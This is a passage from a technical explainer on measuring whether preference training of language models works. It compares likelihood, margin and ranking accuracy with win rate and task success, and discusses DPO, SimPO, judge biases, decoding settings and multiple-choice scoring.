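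Most mathematics problems also have many acceptable responses. The final answer may be unique, but the preferred response is a whole solution, and there are usually many valid ones. Pang and colleagues trained on 10 to 20 pairs per problem, with correct solutions that mostly came from the model itself. Their supervised term therefore raised the likelihood of several good responses the model could already write. This is closer to raising the total probability of good responses, as MaxRL does, than to raising the likelihood of one stored response. UltraFeedback, by contrast, has one preferred response per prompt, usually from a different model.

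The source of the preferred responses could therefore matter as much as the number of acceptable answers. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear whether the term is needed when the responses come from other models. Zhao and colleagues' summaries suggest that raising likelihood can also work in an open-ended task if the model trains on its own best outputs. But the supervised term made the mathematics agents worse even though they also trained on their own correct solutions, perhaps because they had already learned most of what they could from those solutions.

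## Measuring success by what the model generates

A higher likelihood of preferred responses sometimes goes with better outputs and sometimes with worse ones, so developers need another way to tell whether preference training has worked. They can choose from several measures, which differ mainly in whose responses they score.

| Measure | What it reports | Responses scored | Would the model write them? |
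|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred-response likelihood | How probable the preferred responses are | Stored | Perhaps never |
| Margin | How much further the preferred response's log-likelihood has moved than the dispreferred one's | Stored pairs | Perhaps never |
| Ranking accuracy | Share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher likelihood | Stored pairs | Perhaps never |
| Implicit reward accuracy | Share of pairs with a positive margin | Stored pairs | Perhaps never |
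| Win rate | Share of comparisons that the model's response wins | New samples | Yes, with the same decoding settings |
| Task success | Share of outputs that pass a check, such as a correct final answer | New samples | Yes, with the same decoding settings |

If the stored pairs are on-policy, the model could have written them at the start of training, but it may no longer write them by the end.

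The same pair can count as correct on one measure and wrong on another. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood of −80 and the dispreferred one −60, and training changes these to −85 and −75. The preferred response has become less likely. The margin is $-5 - (-15) = 10$, so the pair is correct for implicit reward accuracy. But the dispreferred response is still about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one, so the pair is wrong for ranking accuracy.

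### Models often rank the worse response higher

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that most preference-trained models had a ranking accuracy (how often a model gives the preferred response a higher likelihood than the rejected one) below 60% on common preference datasets. On one dataset, the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, along with two models trained with DPO, ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their likelihood, but averaging the log-likelihood over tokens raised the figures only to 53% or 54%.

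Even ideal training would not rank every pair correctly. If a share $a$ of people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and two thirds of people prefer $y_w$, the last factor is $2^{10}$, or 1,024. If the reference model made $y_l$ a million times as probable as $y_w$, the ideal model would still make $y_l$ nearly 1,000 times as probable. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) likewise point out in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* that the ideal model can favour a response with a lower reward because it inherits the reference model's biases.

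This explains only a small part of the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated that ideal training would have given the four models a ranking accuracy of 93% to 99% at the median $\beta$ they considered. Those figures may be somewhat too high, because the calculation treats a preference as almost certain whenever all raters agreed.

Most of the shortfall arises because training stops long before it reaches the ideal solution. Let $c$ be the lead in log-likelihood that the reference model gives to the dispreferred response. The trained model ranks the pair correctly only when the margin reaches $c$, which means that the DPO loss on that pair must satisfy

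$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

If the reference model gives the worse response a log-likelihood lead of 10, DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ must reduce the loss on that pair from 0.69 to 0.31 to correct the ranking. For a lead of 50, the loss must fall to 0.007. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its initially wrong rankings by the time the validation loss was lowest. Training mostly widened the margin on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly.

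A model with low ranking accuracy can still write well. Both responses in a pair may be in a style that the model never uses, so how it ranks them has little effect on what it generates. A model could also learn to rank pairs well without learning to write well. Chen and colleagues therefore don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality.

One experiment compared ranking accuracy with win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 responses from Pythia 2.8B at several points during DPO. Early in training, the two measures rose together. Once the model had moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. Ranking accuracy can therefore be a useful guide early in training, but it can't be used on its own to tell when it has stopped being useful.

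Implicit reward accuracy seems to be a worse guide. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each with seven values of $\beta$. For DPO and the hinge loss, implicit reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more informative. With a weak constraint, the largest model's win rate peaked in the first quarter of the epoch and then declined in most runs.

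### The theorem behind win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue on theoretical grounds for preferring win rate to these measures. They ask how to score a model when the only available information is which responses people prefer, and they impose two conditions.

The score must reflect people's preferences. If there is only one prompt, and the model and its competitor each always give one fixed response to it, the score must go up whenever people become more likely to prefer the model's response to the competitor's.

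The score must also weight each response by how often it occurs. If a model behaves like model 1 for 70% of its responses and like model 2 for the other 30%, its score must be 70% of model 1's score plus 30% of model 2's. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and to mixtures of competitors.

They prove that every score meeting both conditions has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(y \mid x)}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim \pi_0(y_0 \mid x)}\Big[h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

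where $\pi_0$ is the competitor, $P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)$ is the chance that people prefer $y$ to $y_0$, and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. One can see why by treating a model as a mixture of simpler models, each of which always gives one response. The condition on frequency makes the score a weighted average over these simpler models, and the condition on preferences determines each term of the average. Ordinary win rate is the case where $h$ leaves the probability unchanged. Under the Bradley-Terry assumption, average reward also belongs to this family, apart from a constant.

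Ranking accuracy doesn't meet the condition on frequency, because it counts a stored pair the same whether the model would write those responses half the time or never. The likelihood of preferred responses doesn't meet it either, since in the earlier four-response example that likelihood could rise while the average sample got worse.

The theorem does not specify $h$, and the choice can change which model scores higher. Suppose people prefer every response from model 1 to the competitor's with probability 0.6. For model 2, that probability is 0.99 for 65% of its responses and 0.01 for the rest. Model 2 has the higher ordinary win rate, at 0.65 against 0.60. If $h$ is the logarithm, model 1 scores higher, at −0.51 against −1.62, because the logarithm heavily penalises near-certain losses.

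The condition on frequency is also a substantive choice, because it rules out scores that depend on the variety of a model's responses or on the quality of its worst 1%. Neither is a simple average over responses. A developer who cares about either needs additional measures, so the claim that "only win rate counts" holds only for someone who accepts both conditions.

### A better loss with a worse win rate

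DPO and win-rate maximisation can share an ideal solution but rank two imperfect models differently. Zhang and Ranganath show this with one prompt and three possible responses. People prefer A to B with probability 0.9, B to C with probability 0.6, and A to C with probability 0.93. The starting model is also the competitor, and $\beta$ is 1.

| | A | B | C | DPO loss | Win rate | KL divergence from the start |
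|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Model P | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Model Q | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | slightly over 0.70 | 0.86 |

P has the lower DPO loss, but Q wins more often and stays closer to the starting model. Q generates the worst response 1% of the time, compared with 33% for P.

The reason is that the DPO loss treats the margin as a prediction of what people prefer and penalises overconfidence. Q has made C so much less probable that its margin predicts that 97% of people prefer B to C, when the true figure is 60%. P gets the order wrong and predicts 15%. The loss on this comparison is 1.44 for Q and 1.22 for P, so DPO penalises Q's overconfidence more than P's incorrect order. Win rate, by contrast, improves when the model writes B instead of C.

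The mismatch occurs in this example even under the best conditions for DPO, with pairs sampled from the current model and the competitor, and people's preferences known exactly.

Fine-tuning on preferred responses has a further limitation. Suppose the starting model writes both responses in every pair and training then fits the preferred ones perfectly. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the new model's win rate against the starting model is

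$$0.5 + 2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}(w)\big]$$

where $w$ is the average chance that a response beats one from the starting model, and the variance is over the starting model's responses. If all the responses are equally good, the variance is zero and fine-tuning achieves nothing. If they differ in quality and people always agree on the better one, $w$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its variance is 1/12, and the win rate is 2/3. So one round of maximising the likelihood of preferred responses can raise the win rate from 50% to 67% at best, even with unlimited data.

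Methods that optimise win rate directly don't have this limit, but they fell short in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, using the same judge model to label the training pairs and grade the results. RLHF, which counts as a direct method under the Bradley-Terry assumption, did much worse than its ideal solution would. Giving the training algorithm the judge's exact preferences didn't help, so errors in the reward model weren't the main cause. On one dataset, win rates against the starting model ranged from 35% to 68% across the 12 settings with exact preferences, and half were below 50%.

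The final training loss, which measures how well the optimisation succeeded, predicted win rate better than $\beta$, the choice of $h$ or the source of the preferences did. Zhang and Ranganath therefore suggest repeating direct optimisation with several random seeds. For DPO and its relatives, they recommend choosing checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

### Bringing the training reward closer to generation

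Other researchers keep the simplicity of direct alignment methods but tie the reward more closely to how the model generates text. In DPO, a response's reward depends on how much its likelihood has changed since the start of training, whereas the model generates text from its current probabilities alone. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found in *SimPO* that in almost half of the training pairs DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly, the dispreferred response still had the higher average log-likelihood.

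SimPO therefore drops the reference model and uses the average log-likelihood per token as the reward:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the target lead for the preferred response. Suppose the preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-likelihood of −100, and the dispreferred one has 50 tokens and a log-likelihood of −60. The averages per token are −1.0 and −1.2. With $\beta = 2$, the preferred response leads by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is short of the target if $\gamma$ is 0.5.

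In four settings with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, SimPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's. When SimPO did not divide log-likelihood by response length, Mistral's win rate fell from 21.5% to 11.9% and the model wrote long, repetitive text. When the preferred response is longer, a loss based on total log-likelihood has to raise that response's token probabilities excessively to score it above the rejected one.

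These results don't show that SimPO works because its reward matches generation. Beam search commonly ranks outputs by average log-likelihood, but sampling doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues note that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. Also, as Meng and colleagues raised $\gamma$, the share of held-out pairs that SimPO's reward ranked correctly kept increasing, but win rate rose and then fell.

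In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) focus on the start of the response. DPO and SimPO weight every token equally, but a mistake near the beginning affects everything the model writes afterwards. They truncated the responses in 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs at different points, had a model complete them, and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality between preferred and dispreferred responses appeared early, and later tokens added less and less to it.

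One method cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one, then trains as usual. Because lengths vary across pairs, the training covers comparisons of many lengths. With Mistral 7B, it raised DPO's length-adjusted win rate from 12.9% to 24.7%. In safety training, where a refusal usually differs from a harmful answer in its first few words, the method raised the share of safe responses from 45.2% to 82.1%.

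Attention to early tokens may not be the main reason the win rate improved. Xiao and colleagues also tested SamPO, which counters length bias by computing the reward on a random subset of tokens, and D²PO, which gives early tokens more weight but doesn't equalise lengths.

| Length-adjusted win rate, Mistral 7B | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 12.9% | 20.0% |
| Random subset of tokens (SamPO) | 22.4% | 19.6% |
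| More weight on early tokens (D²PO) | 15.1% | 12.5% |
| Equal-length truncation | 24.7% | 24.2% |

For DPO, the random subset produced most of the gain without emphasizing early tokens, and giving early tokens extra weight helped little. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from removing the effect of length. Truncation still added 4.2 points with SimPO, which already adjusts for length, so it must have some other benefit too. Truncation is unsuitable when quality depends on the end of the response, such as the final answer to a math problem.

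### Scoring answers that the model doesn't write

Task success measures what a model generates only if the model writes its answers, and many multiple-choice tests don't require that. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score answers by probability. In cloze scoring, the tester appends each option to the question and takes the one with the highest log-probability, often averaged over its tokens, as the model's answer. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the options, and the letter the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer.

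The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers may not match what it would say. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities misrepresented the written answers of instruction-tuned models, especially on sensitive questions that a model might refuse to answer. Even if a model would start its reply with "I can't answer that", comparing the probabilities of A, B, C and D still selects one of them as its answer.

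Recent studies show that the size of the disagreement between likelihoods and generated answers depends on what the tester scores. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) tested 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters on about 89,000 multiple-choice questions. They turned each option into a statement, so that in a question about the capital of France, "Paris" would become "The capital of France is Paris." They then compared how often the true statement had the highest average likelihood with how often the model gave the right answer when asked.

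Small models were often better at ranking statements than at answering questions. Ranking accuracy improved slowly with size, while written answers improved sharply, so large models were much better at answering than at ranking. But when Bondielli and colleagues scored the options in the context of the original question, accuracy grew with size in much the same way as for written answers. So probability scoring can track written answers across models if the prompt presents the same task. The study left out models that reason before answering, where the gap between scoring an option immediately and letting the model reason first could be larger.

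Two tests with similar average scores can still disagree on individual questions. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models used the right pronouns for people. One test checked whether the correct pronoun made a sentence most probable, and the other checked the first pronoun the model wrote when continuing the text. The two tests gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases.

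Two unrelated tests can agree on about 80% of cases. If each found the correct pronoun in 90% of cases, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. On one of the three datasets, the correlation between the two results was between −0.05 and 0.18 for every combination of model and pronoun for which Subramonian and colleagues could calculate it. On that dataset, whether a model gave the correct pronoun the highest probability therefore barely predicted whether it would write that pronoun.

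The generation test's automatic check was too narrow. People who read 2,400 of the continuations found models avoiding pronouns, commenting on them or adding other gendered words, none of which the check could detect.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) illustrates how the choice of measure affects which model a developer selects. Llama-3.2-3B assigned human-written responses a clearly higher likelihood than Qwen2.5-3B did, but the two models' own outputs overlapped with those responses about equally. Likelihood scoring gives a model the correct text up to each token, whereas during generation the model has to continue from the tokens it has already produced, including its mistakes.

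Some researchers see this as a reason to use both kinds of test. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, found that models' answers to questions about grammar didn't reflect any special knowledge of their own sentence probabilities. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) suggests that the two methods may test different abilities, so a linguist might need both. A developer who wants to know what users will see has much less reason to give the two methods equal weight.

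Likelihood can mislead even when measured on generated text. Generative perplexity measures how predictable a model's samples are to another language model. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) reports that crude generators can score very well by producing artificially predictable text. One had the second-best perplexity on a dataset of web text, but a judge model ranked it last. GPT-2's repetitive beam search outputs had shown the same weakness years earlier.

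### What win rate can miss

Win rate depends on the judge. Human judges are the usual standard, but Chen and colleagues note that they cost a lot and that results can vary with the pool of workers. Language models are cheaper but have their own biases and sometimes miss when a response violates instructions. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, people and the judge Nemotron each ranked 12 text generators and real text. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.67, which is useful but far from perfect.

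Meng and colleagues' best model suggests how much the choice of judge can matter. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, their 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had a length-adjusted win rate of 72.4%, compared with 55.0% for a later version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote, their model ranked 25th. The original Gemma model ranked 36th, so SimPO had still helped. The two tests use different prompts, so the judge may not account for all of the difference.

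Many judges also favour longer responses. In one of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, a method called CPO produced responses about 50% longer on average than SimPO's. CPO beat SimPO by 22.6% to 21.0% on Arena-Hard, which doesn't adjust for length, but lost by 23.8% to 32.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with a length adjustment.

Xiao and colleagues' method gave a similarly mixed result for Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with DPO. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the unadjusted win rate fell from 63.3% to 58.2% and the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Responses became 19% shorter, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the falls to the judges' preference for long answers. That is plausible, but shorter responses can also leave out useful content, and these scores can't distinguish between the two explanations.

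A win rate also depends on the model's decoding settings. Berdoz and colleagues changed only how they generated text from models trained with DPO. At each step, their method keeps the tokens that are reasonably probable under the trained model, then picks the one whose probability has risen most relative to the reference model. If training has lowered one token's probability from 0.60 to 0.50 and raised another's from 0.15 to 0.30, greedy search picks the first token, while this method picks the second.

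Across four models on UltraFeedback prompts, the new method's responses beat those from greedy search 78% to 86% of the time. Both methods used the same trained models, so the likelihoods, margins and ranking accuracies were identical. Using the reference model during generation is a bigger change than most developers make, but ordinary settings matter too. In Karan and Du's tests, lowering the temperature also brought gains. A comparison between two training methods is therefore reliable only if both models use generation settings that suit them, or the settings that users will get.

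Each measurement also requires new responses and judgments, so benchmarks tend to be small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, Arena-Hard has 500 and MT-Bench has 80. With 805 independent comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a difference of 2 or 3 points between methods may be noise. Meng and colleagues found that MT-Bench could barely distinguish between methods.

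Small test sets usually miss rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous response once in 10,000 prompts, a test with 805 prompts has only an 8% chance of including one. A service that answers 10 million such prompts a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous responses. Even if the test includes one, losing that comparison lowers the model's win rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. Evaluators therefore need prompts designed to provoke such failures and a separate count of serious errors.

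### What likelihood is still good for

Likelihood can help measure some rare failures, because one pass of the model gives the probability of a specific output, however small. Yoshida and colleagues used this to measure Guanaco's tiny chance of an empty response, which 805 samples would almost certainly have missed. The method works only for outputs that someone has thought to check. A harmful answer can also be worded in thousands of ways, so its total probability may be far higher than that of any one version. If a top-p threshold removes an output, its likelihood overstates the risk.

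Likelihood is also useful for models that can't yet follow instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives this as one reason researchers used to score the listed options instead of reading the model's answers. The reason still applies to some models, such as the small ones in Bondielli and colleagues' study, which ranked true statements better than they answered questions. Scoring fixed options also gives the same result every time and avoids having to extract an answer from free text. But developers of closed models often don't reveal the necessary probabilities, so *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open models by log-likelihood and closed ones by their written answers, which makes comparisons between the two groups less certain.

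The main advantage of likelihood checks during training is that they take less compute than generating responses. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) proposes replacing some generation tests with likelihood or multiple-choice versions, which a developer can run far more often than a full comparison of generated responses. These checks can reveal a collapse like the one in the text-to-speech models, or damage to a task that the preference data didn't cover, as in Yuan's labelling test. A sudden change is a reason to generate and read responses from that checkpoint, though responses are still worth reading when the curve is steady.
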